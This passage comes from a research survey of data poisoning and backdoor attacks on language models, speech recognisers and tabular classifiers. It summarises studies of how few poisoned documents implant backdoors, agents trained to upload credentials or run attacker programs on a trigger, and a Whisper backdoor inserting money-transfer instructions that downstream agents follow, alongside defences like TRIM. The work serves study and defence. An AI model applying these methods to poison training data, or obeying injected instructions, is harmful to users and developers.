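The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest model in the table, but it did not need more poisoned documents. The models also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. This fits the loan example, in which clean data without the trigger barely affected the trigger's weight.

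The count matters less when the attacker wants to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random, at higher rates than most backdoor attacks use, and measured the perplexity of clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

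where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the damage depends on the share of poison, because the poison competes with the clean text.

### What changes the number needed

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded about equally often on models trained on the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the poisoning rate.

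The exception was that the attack needed more poison samples in total when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. They suspect that a model has to make a certain number of updates on poisoned data, and packing the samples together means fewer updates. The amount of clean text the model had seen beforehand mattered little. At the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, three checkpoints from different points in Pythia's training all learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches.

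In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They mixed the poison with harmless questions and with harmful ones that the model refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poison samples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

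The results for Llama fit a formula in which $\beta$ is the number of poison samples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

To keep the success rate constant, $0.86^\beta \log n$ must stay the same. Increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies $\log n$ by 5/3, and about 3.4 more poison samples would offset that. The number of poison samples needed therefore grows extremely slowly with $n$. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit their data just as well, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

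Training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. Reducing GPT-3.5-Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poison samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. For Llama, poison worked best when it was mixed randomly with the clean data. Poison at the start of training was mostly ineffective because later training on clean data removed the backdoor. At the end of training, 100 poison samples worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if it had already fallen close to zero.

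### Larger models and the same amount of poison

Larger models train on more clean data, but that could be offset if they also learn more from each example. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) varied the model while keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. They poisoned 25 to 100 examples in each set, or 0.5% to 2%.

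The poison was meant to make the models answer harmful requests, express a political bias, or write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Bowen and colleagues scored how much of the behaviour each model learned, then fitted a line to the scores against the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| Poisoned behaviour | Slope after five passes through the data | P-value |
|---|---|---|
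| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in a certain year | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the top row means that a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is weakest for the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tried in 2024 didn't learn that behaviour, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it at the highest poisoning rate.

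The trend didn't hold for Google's Gemma-2 series, whose larger versions learned less of the harmful and biased behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could be because of how Google trained the series, or because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the slope for insecure code was also statistically significant from the second pass onwards. In an earlier comparison by Wan and colleagues, the two larger models were much more vulnerable than the smallest to one attack, but the largest was the least vulnerable to another.

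### When clean data strengthens the poison

The results so far suggest that clean data hardly weakens a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can even strengthen one. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular name. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German. The same model, without the instruction, also wrote lists for other users.

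A fresh copy of the model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even after longer training. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4%. When the researchers instead added 100,000 clean lists to the original 5,000 poisoned ones, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the trigger name and on none of the control prompts. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were.

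This attack works because the numbers a model generates can pass on a trait to another model that started with the same weights. The poison would be very hard to find by reading it. But the strengthening also occurred in tests without this hidden transfer. With 600 old-fashioned bird names as poison, adding 20,000 modern bird names raised the share of answers in the style of a nineteenth-century person from 8% to 72% when the trigger name was present. With 100 poison samples, a different model reached only 8%.

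Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Every poison sample contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, so the poison alone doesn't show which of them the trait belongs to. Suppose the task has weight $u$ and the trigger has weight $v$. There are 100 poison samples with the trait and $k$ clean samples that have the task but not the trait. If the penalty makes it cheaper to use the task's weight, training might minimise

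$$100(1-u-v)^2 + k u^2 + u^2 + 9v^2.$$

| Clean samples, $k$ | Weight of the task | Weight of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Clean samples show the task without the trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger rather than the task. This only works if the clean data resemble the poison. Adding unrelated instruction data weakened the effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Similar clean data may also matter for the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, who always added one refused harmful request for every poison sample. Those refusals would have helped the model learn to answer harmful requests only when the trigger is present.

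Pallakonda and colleagues found a similar role for clean data when they trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload a user's credentials, with a certain year as the trigger. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned conversations separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poison samples reached a 90% success rate, even when those samples made up nearly half of the data. Reaching that rate became common from about 1,000 poison samples. When poison samples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

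Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, while Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in their fine-tuning tests. The higher threshold suggests that a complex action needs more poisoned examples than a change of language, although the models and training settings also differed. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

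### Complex behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German partly because they could measure them during pretraining. A pretrained model may continue a harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be detected only after the developer has trained the model to refuse. They therefore left open whether more complex behaviour can be implanted with as little poison, and whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

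In the same study, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Training the model to answer German questions in English almost eliminated it, and 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30%.

Hu and colleagues studied both questions in 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained each model to act as an agent, using only clean data for instruction tuning, preference training and practice on computer tasks. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

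Some of the poisoned documents were imitation conversations in which the agent carried out the command. Others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as a manual or forum answer might. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | File path, described | File path, imitated | Rare string, described | Rare string, imitated |
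|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Text that described a behavior worked far better as poison than text that imitated it. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily replaces a learned pattern of conversation but doesn't correct a false claim the model has learned. An image classifier can't be poisoned with descriptions, because it can learn a rule only from examples.

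The attack looks more reliable when measured over 32 tries than it is on a single request. In one try, the largest model produced the command for 50.9% of prompts containing the file path and 1.8% of those containing the rare string. Results also varied widely between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path.

The backdoor survived later training almost unchanged. With the file path and the described rule, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. This seems to conflict with the findings on the German backdoor, but the clean training was different. Souly and colleagues trained their models directly against the unwanted behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues used clean data that taught the agent to use a computer but didn't train it against the false rule.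 A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor is more likely to train a model the way Hu and colleagues did.

The results don't support a figure of 250 documents for this kind of attack. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the training data, the rare string's success rate in the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4%, in a single run at each level. The smaller dose was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Because all their models trained on 100 billion tokens, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, so the experiment can't show which matters for complex behaviour.

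## What is different about poisoning audio?

A sound recording is a long list of numbers, so an attacker can change it slightly, as they can the pixels of a picture but not the words of a text. But software discards much of a recording before the model processes it, and playing the recording in a room changes the sound. A speech recogniser also produces a sequence of words instead of a single label, so an attacker may have to cause many small errors at once.

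### From sound wave to features

A recording device measures the signal from its microphone at regular intervals. These measurements are called samples, and the number taken per second is the sampling rate. A recording can only represent frequencies below half that rate, because the samples of a higher-frequency wave would be identical to those of some lower-frequency one. Speech recognisers usually work at 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), which keeps nothing above 8 kHz. A telephone line keeps only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz.

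Software then cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, so a one-second clip gave about 98 of them. A Fourier transform computes how much of each frequency a frame contains, and placing the results side by side gives a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time. Many systems then group the frequencies into bands that imitate human hearing and compress each frame into a few numbers, called MFCCs. In those systems, a change to the recording can affect the model only if it changes the MFCCs.

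A loud sound keeps people from hearing quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so an attacker can hide changes to the audio under the speech. The attacker can calculate how much noise the speech in each frame will mask.

Poison usually enters the training data as a file, but at test time the attacker may have to play a sound aloud. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, and the walls return delayed copies of the sound. If $x_t$ is the original sound at time step $t$, the microphone receives roughly

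$$y_t = \sum_k h_k\, x_{t-k},$$

where $h_k$ is the strength of the copy that arrives $k$ steps late. An echo that lasts half a second spreads each frame over about 50 later ones. A model that learned a trigger from clean files may not respond to this version.

### Making a recogniser mishear one recording

Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) describe *VenoMave* as the first poisoning attack on speech recognition. It is a targeted attack that can, for example, make the system transcribe one particular recording of "eight" as "nine".

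The attack targets a hybrid speech recogniser, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The network estimates which state (a small piece of a word) each audio frame belongs to. The hidden Markov model describes which states can follow each other, and a decoder uses it to find the most probable sequence of words. In one example, "eight" has five states, "nine" has three, and the recording has six frames. The attacker has to make those six frames look like the three states of "nine" in the right order.

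If the poison fooled the network on each frame 90% of the time, independently, it would fool it on all six frames only $0.9^6 = 53\%$ of the time. The attacker doesn't always need all six, because the decoder can tolerate some frames that don't fit, but an attack on an image classifier needs only one misclassification.

The attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a state of "nine" for each frame of the target, based on how often each state occurs in the training data.
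2. For each target frame, pick training frames that already have the chosen state. If the target frame's true state is common, pick more of them, because they have to outweigh more clean frames.
3. Train several surrogate models from scratch, then alter the chosen frames so that their average embedding matches that of the target frame.
4. Train new surrogates on the altered data and repeat.

Step 3 uses the same idea as Bullseye Polytope, which has the same lead author. Training new surrogates in every round prepares the poison for a victim model that is also trained from scratch.

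Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack on TIDIGITS, a set of spoken digit sequences with 8,623 training recordings. It succeeded on 26 of 30 targets (86.7%) with eight surrogates and on 13 with one. Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 98.8% to 97.8%. The altered audio lasted 25 seconds on average, or 0.17% of the training set, but it was spread over about 388 recordings, so the attacker needs access to about 4.5% of the files.

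The attack stopped as soon as a victim model trained on the poison made the intended mistake, which could inflate the success rate. But the finished poison also worked on 24 to 26 of the 30 targets when the victim used other networks or training settings, and on 26 when the attacker's and victim's recordings had no speakers in common.

The attack altered 0.14% of the audio in Speech Commands, a dataset of single spoken words with a vocabulary of 35. Aghakhani and colleagues report a success rate of 80%, but their results for the 15 individual targets show 11 successes, or 73%.

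They also tried to hide the changes by limiting how far the added noise could exceed the threshold of hearing.

| Allowed excess over the hearing threshold | Attack success rate on TIDIGITS |
|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0% |
| 30 dB | 43% |
| 40 dB | 67% |
| 50 dB | 80% |
| No limit | 87% |

The 30 dB limit weakened the attack without making the poison more convincing. When 23 people transcribed poison samples, they wrote down the original words 87% of the time with no limit and 85% with the limit, so roughly one sample in seven was not really clean-label.

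The over-the-air test simulated playing the target recordings in three rooms, without a real loudspeaker or microphone. The attack's success rate ranged from 33% to 73% and was generally lower when echoes lasted longer. The poison was not designed for echoes, so an attacker who accounted for them might do better.

An attacker using VenoMave doesn't have to know the victim's network, but does have to know how the recogniser divides words into states. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, note that speech recognition has since shifted towards models such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn sound directly into text. An attacker would have to redesign VenoMave for these models, because it relies on labelled states that they don't use.

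### A trigger that people can't hear

Koffas and colleagues needed much less knowledge of the model. They planted a backdoor with a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, and gave the poison samples false labels. The attacker doesn't know the network or how the victim trains it, but the attack works only if the victim records and processes sound at a sampling rate above 42 kHz.

Koffas and colleagues took clean clips from Speech Commands and converted them from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz. They used a ten-word and a 30-word version of the dataset, and trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step. They repeated each experiment 15 times.

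With a tone of only 20 milliseconds, 200 poison samples gave nearly perfect success on both convolutional networks. Longer tones needed fewer samples, and the longest worked well with as few as 20. The attack was less successful on the LSTM, even with more poison samples. Its attention layer, which weights the parts of a clip by importance, still ignored a short tone in the middle of the clip even when the training data included 200 poison samples.

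Splitting a short tone into five pieces made it more effective on the smaller convolutional network and the LSTM, possibly because the pieces overlap more frames. A 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five frames, while five separate 4-millisecond tones overlap about three frames each, or nearly 15 in total.

In most of their tests on convolutional networks, Koffas and colleagues used at most 80 poison samples. Eighty samples made up 0.59% of the smaller training set and 0.21% of the larger one, but the results for the two sets didn't differ significantly. This fits the finding on language models that the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the training data, though the larger set here was less than three times the size of the smaller.

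The conversion to 44.1 kHz probably made the backdoor easier to learn. Conversion can't restore frequencies that the original recording lacked, so every clean clip was practically empty above 8 kHz, and the tone stood out like a bright pixel in the dark corner of a digit image. Recordings made at 44.1 kHz would contain some real sound at those frequencies, so the attacker might need a louder tone or more poisoned clips.

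Koffas and colleagues also tried the attack on a real phone, using an app they had modified to run a poisoned network. In a silent room, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time when home cinema speakers played the tone up to a metre away. A laptop's speakers worked reliably only when the phone was right next to them. When someone spoke at normal volume, the speech overpowered the tone and the attack generally failed. Filtering out frequencies above the range of hearing would also stop the attack, and so would recording at 16 kHz.

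An attacker can get around the sampling limit if the microphone distorts the sound. A microphone's output often includes a small part proportional to the square of its input. If tones of 38 and 40 kHz arrive together, the squared part contains a tone at their difference, 2 kHz, which a 16 kHz recording keeps. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) describes how attackers use this effect to send silent commands to voice assistants, and notes that they need special ultrasonic equipment. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a poisoning attack that uses the same effect. The training files contain the sound that the microphone would produce, and the attacker later plays the ultrasonic version. The trigger is audible in the training files but not to people in the room when the attacker plays it.

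### Recognising people who aren't in the training data

A speaker-verification system checks whether callers are who they claim to be. A developer first trains a network on recordings of many people, so that recordings of the same person have similar embeddings and those of different people don't. Each customer then records a few sentences, and the system stores the average embedding of those recordings. It later accepts anyone whose embedding is similar enough to the stored one.

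The customers usually don't appear in the training data, so the attacker can't connect a trigger to their labels. The attacker could add the same trigger to every training speaker's recordings, hoping that it will pass for anyone, but training pushes those speakers apart. Suppose there are $n$ speakers, their embeddings all have length 1, and the cosine between any two is $\rho$. The direction closest to all of them is their average, and its cosine with each speaker is

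$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}},$$

which is about $\sqrt{\rho}$ when $n$ is large. If $\rho = 0.1$, the trigger's similarity to each speaker is at most about 0.32, far below a typical threshold such as 0.75. It would reach 0.77 if $\rho$ were 0.6, but then the system would have trouble telling real people apart.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, found both problems in practice. They also sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own quiet tone as a trigger. At test time, the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn. The table shows the results for one network at a 15% poisoning rate. The error rate is the average of the share of impostors accepted and the share of genuine speakers rejected.

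| Attack | TIMIT, error rate | TIMIT, attack success | VoxCeleb, error rate | VoxCeleb, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| One trigger for all speakers | 7.7% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% |
| One trigger per group | 5.3% | 63.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |

The single trigger either failed or ruined the system. The grouped triggers did much better, but Zhai and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 tones passed, so a bank that blocks callers after a few failed attempts would probably stop many of these attacks.

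In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) returned to a single trigger. They used a surrogate model to average the embeddings of all the training speakers, then generated speech in that average voice. They added this speech to each speaker's recordings, so that it made up 15% of the audio, and fine-tuned six pretrained models on the result. The models accepted the trigger as a match for 71% to 100% of 310 enrolled speakers.

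These figures overstate what the poison did. Two of the models, VGG-M and ECAPA, accepted the same trigger for 52% and 64% of the speakers before any poisoning. With less poison, the success rate on VGG-M fell as low as 43%, below its rate without poison. Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a success for every model, and that threshold may be too low for some of them. The evidence is stronger for two other models, ResNet-50 and AERT, where 1% poison still gave a success rate of around 40%, compared with 5% and 0% without it.

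This attack also worked with real equipment. When a loudspeaker played the trigger to a phone up to a metre away, the success rate was mostly above 80%. To make the attack work over telephone calls, Guo and colleagues added noise to the poison in the training data, removed the frequencies that a phone line doesn't carry, and reduced the sound's resolution. The attacker then played the undistorted trigger, and the phone line changed it into something close to what the model had learned. The success rate averaged more than 60%.

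The average voice also makes the poison easy to find. Guo and colleagues computed the mean embedding of a dataset with 50 poison samples among 2,550 recordings and removed every recording whose embedding was very close to it. This removed all 50 poison samples and no clean recordings. A standard defence that looks for separate clusters of poison found only 8% to 28% of the poison.

An attacker who wants to impersonate one particular person can use a similar-sounding speaker from the training data as a stand-in. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, did this with clicking sounds as triggers. The success rate reached 90% when the two voices were very similar. Unlike Guo and colleagues' attacker, this one presumably needs a recording of the victim to find a good match.

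### Speech models and audio language models

Newer attacks target large pretrained speech recognisers and audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text. *Hidden in Plain Sound* poisoned Whisper using everyday background sounds as triggers. According to Krčo and colleagues, software that detects speech and cuts out everything else can weaken this attack, because the trigger isn't speech.

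That defence shouldn't work when the trigger is a quality of the speech itself. In *Hidden in the Noise* (2025), emotional speech activated backdoors in three audio language models more than 90% of the time when 3% of the data was poisoned. Accents were harder for the models to learn. With 5% of the data poisoned, accent triggers worked 80% of the time on MiniCPM-o but only 38% to 43% on two Qwen models. *SPBA* (2025) uses a speech generator to produce such triggers, so the attacker doesn't have to record anyone.

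Audio poisoning has much less evidence behind it than image or text poisoning. The section on backdoors in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) relies on a single study. Availability attacks seem to be even rarer, and *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes one on audio classifiers, WaveFuzz, as an exception. None of the audio studies described here compares many attacks under the same conditions, as the image benchmark did. None trains models of different sizes from scratch to see how much poison they need, as the text experiments did. Most over-the-air tests used a few devices at short range, or simulated rooms.

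In one of the most detailed recent studies, published in October 2026, Krčo and colleagues used one person's natural voice as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to play or add anything at test time. They relabelled two minutes of real speech by the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech, and mixed these with ordinary recordings of other people. Whisper-medium then replaced the speaker's words with a fixed phrase in 90% of new clips of Dench and 1.7% of clips of other speakers. With four other actors' voices as triggers, the success rate was between 50% and 68%.

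This attacker runs the fine-tuning, which most poisoning attackers can't do, and begins it with a stage that teaches the model to tell speakers apart. Without that stage, the fixed phrase appeared about as often, so poisoned data alone might be enough for a simple backdoor. But the attacker still chose the training settings and repeated each poison sample 12 times. The stage mattered more when the model had to reverse the meaning of each sentence by adding or removing "not", where it raised the success rate from 13% to 35%.

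Noise lowered the success rate of the fixed phrase only to 81%, and echo only to 84%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53% on average, but the results varied greatly among the three training runs.

The damage can spread to other systems that rely on the transcript. In another test, 93% of Whisper's transcripts of the target's clips contained an added instruction to transfer money. Agents that received these transcripts in a simulated bank made the transfer 48% to 82% of the time, depending on the agent.

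Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely, even when the new data didn't include the target's voice. Further training was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio language model, where recordings of parliamentary speeches lowered the backdoor's average success rate only from 46% to 32%. Krčo and colleagues tested this on only two target speakers.

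## What limits an attacker who poisons tables, logs and graphs?

An attacker can slightly change the numbers in a photograph or recording and still leave it usable. A row in a table describes something specific, such as a loan, a patient or a network connection, and most combinations of numbers don't describe anything that could exist. Attackers therefore lose much of the freedom that attacks on images rely on, although some attacks are unaffected.

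### Rows that can't exist

Table columns have types and ranges. A packet count is a whole number, a country comes from a fixed list, and an age isn't negative. Columns also depend on one another. CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic, has one column for the standard deviation of packet lengths and another for their variance, which must be the square of the first.

Suppose a company trains an intrusion detector on connection records, and an attacker uses a gradient to find the most damaging change to each column. The gradient is computed as if the columns were independent, so following it can produce a row that makes no sense.

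| Column | Real connection | After free changes | A possible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 4,900 | 5,600 |
| Duration in seconds | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Bytes per packet | 500 | 560 | 560 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,900 | 2,800 |

A connection can't have 10.4 packets. Even if it could, 4,900 bytes would average 471 per packet, not 560, and 2,333 per second, not 2,900. The last column of the table keeps the larger packets, but the total number of bytes rises instead of falling. The attacker can choose only three of the five values in the row, because the other two are calculated from them.

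How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can write to the table or only send traffic. An attacker with write access can insert the impossible row, but a simple consistency check would find it. One who can only send traffic can't create such a row, because the company's software calculates the columns from real packets. They may not even control all of the packets, since some are replies from the other computer.

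Label flipping avoids the problem because it keeps real feature values. Examples are Timber, the attack on decision trees by Calzavara and colleagues, and Alparslan's use of wrongly labelled copies of a row.

### Poisoning a regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a dose, so a false answer can be any number in the permitted range. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression. They attacked ordinary least squares and three versions that penalize large weights, using data on health care, loans and house prices.

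They rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1 and kept the poison within that range. Their main attack follows the gradient through training, as the attacks on classifiers do. Those attacks fixed the false label at the start, but this one adjusts the answer in each poison sample together with the features. In the results they highlight, the attack raised the model's mean squared error to 155.7 times that of a clean model, and to 6.83 times the error caused by an earlier attack they had adapted to regression.

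The health data concerned warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack changed the predicted doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93%, and for a tenth of those patients the change was 359%. Jagielski and colleagues also built a faster attack that uses only some statistics of the data and needs very little access to the model, but it generally did less damage.

A small example shows why the range limit isn't much protection. Suppose a clinic has 80 patients. Forty have a rescaled weight of 0.4 and a dose of 0.4, and the other forty have 0.6 for both, so the fitted line rises with a slope of 1. The attacker adds $m$ patients with the maximum weight, 1, and a dose of 0. The slope has the same sign as

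$$0.8 - \frac{20m}{80+m},$$

which turns negative at $m = 4$. Four false patients, or 4.8% of the data, make the model prescribe lower doses to heavier people. They have so much influence because the real patients' weights are close together, and a point far from the rest pulls hardest on the slope.

Each false value is possible by itself. A rule linking the columns, such as a minimum dose for a given weight, would stop this attack, but Jagielski and colleagues limited each column separately. Their attacker therefore had more freedom than many real tables allow.

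The TRIM defence fits the model, sets aside the points furthest from the line, and refits it to the rest, repeating until the result stops changing. In the clinic example, the poisoned line is off by 0.43 for each false patient and by at most 0.13 for any real one. If TRIM removes the four points furthest from the line, the slope returns to 1. In the experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's.

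TRIM's guarantee concerns the average error of a linear model, which is of little use for judging one patient's predicted dose. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives guarantees for single predictions from any kind of model. One of its methods splits the training data among separate models, as Anisetti and colleagues did with forests, and predicts the median. Suppose 20 of 25 models predict a dose of at most 50 mg. Each row that the attacker adds or deletes affects only one model, so after seven such changes at least 13 models still predict at most 50 mg. Those 13 are a majority, so the median also stays at or below 50 mg, whatever the rows contain.

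This protection works without any rule about which rows are possible, but it covers only some predictions. In experiments that included classification, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to 50% of test predictions when the attacker changed 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker changed 4%.

### Triggers in programs

A malware classifier learns from features of program files, such as their size, creation date and the system functions they use. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to find features they can change without breaking the program. They can usually add unused data or another section to a file, but they can't remove a function that the malware needs. The trigger also has to fit into both the harmless programs that serve as poison and the malware that will later carry it.

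In an *explanation-guided* attack, the attacker estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decisions and uses those estimates to choose the trigger. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes a clean-label version, in which the attacker puts the trigger into harmless programs. As in the loan example, correctly labelled poison affects the model less than mislabelled poison, so the choice of features matters more.

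Attackers may find it fairly easy to get the files into the training data. Security companies collect examples of threats from shared platforms such as VirusTotal, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that attackers can submit material there too.

### Triggers in tables

In most tables, the attacker can pick a trigger that breaks none of the table's rules, because the trigger only has to be an unusual value or combination of values. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) introduced an "in-bounds" trigger, whose values stay within each column's normal range. It worked on transformers built for tables, even when it changed the values very little, and on XGBoost, a library for boosted trees.

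Categorical columns are harder for an attacker to use, because a value such as "married" can't be increased slightly. *CatBack* (2025) gets around this by encoding categories as numbers, so that one trigger can cover both categorical and numerical columns. The table gives its attack success rates on census records at a poisoning rate of 1%. The first three models are neural networks designed for tables.

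| Model | Attacker wants class 0 | Attacker wants class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| SAINT | 91.0% | 92.4% |
| TabNet | 97.4% | 82.6% |
| XGBoost | 99.1% | 98.5% |

Accuracy on clean rows was between 85% and 87% for all the models. Boosted trees were at least as easy to attack as the networks, probably because a tree can isolate the trigger with a split or two. Raising the poisoning rate didn't always help the attack. Against SAINT, its success rate for class 1 was 93% at a poisoning rate of 2% and 79% at 5%, so results must vary a good deal between training runs.

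Spectral Signatures worked best of the defences tested in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. This method looks for training examples whose embeddings deviate in the same direction. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost models, don't produce embeddings, so the method can't be applied to them directly.

### How much freedom the attacker needs

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared attackers with different amounts of freedom on the same intrusion data. The researchers tested TabICL and TabPFN-2.5, a newer version of TabPFN. The context had 2,000 labelled rows, half of them attack traffic, and the attacker wanted the model to classify such traffic as harmless. Each test was repeated five times.

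The attacker with the most freedom set some columns to an extreme value in a few rows, labelled those rows harmless, and later put the same values into attack traffic. On CIC-IDS2017, ten such rows, or 0.5% of the context, gave an attack success rate of 95.9% on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL.

However, this trigger lay ten standard deviations above the average, and the experiment included no check on whether a connection could have such values. For example, a yes/no column that is 1 in a tenth of rows has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The trigger would set it to 3.1, which a range check would catch.

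An attacker who could only change labels had much less effect. Relabelling attack rows as harmless at a rate of 10% left both models more than 99% accurate on clean traffic. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs.

The third attacker could only influence which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class, to try to confuse the model near the boundary. This had no systematic effect on accuracy. The result suggests that an attacker can do little harm by choosing among real, correctly labelled rows, though another way of choosing them might work better.

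The comparison mixes two goals, since the backdoor only had to work on rows with the trigger and the other attacks were meant to lower accuracy in general. It also provides little evidence about boosted trees, because Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean data in the backdoor and false-label tests.

### The same poison on four intrusion detectors

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) compared how poisoned training data affects two tree models (a random forest and gradient boosting), logistic regression and a neural network. They used three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. They retrained each model after flipping labels, adding extreme values to records, adding invented outliers, or altering malicious records to look harmless.

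Label flipping did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the forest and gradient boosting lost less. Invented outliers did the least damage and mainly affected logistic regression. The disguised malicious records did serious damage on only one dataset, CICIoT2023, again mostly to logistic regression and the neural network.

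The order of the first three models fits the earlier results on random flips. The neural network's losses are more surprising, because Lu and colleagues had found that even large numbers of mislabelled digits barely affected networks. Wulnye and colleagues don't give their poisoning rate, so it is hard to tell whether they used more poison or networks are more fragile on this kind of data.

Accuracy can also hide failures on rare attacks. On clean CICIoT2023 data, the forest was 99.3% accurate, but its F1 score was only 74%. Most records belong to a few common classes, so a detector could stop recognising a rare attack and its accuracy would barely change.

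### Attacks on the whole table

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used poisoning to test its account of how these models work. The study had found that TabICL compares a new row with the average of each class, while TabPFN uses a weighted vote. Both models depend on distances between rows, so corrupting those distances, or the labels of important rows, should make their predictions worse.

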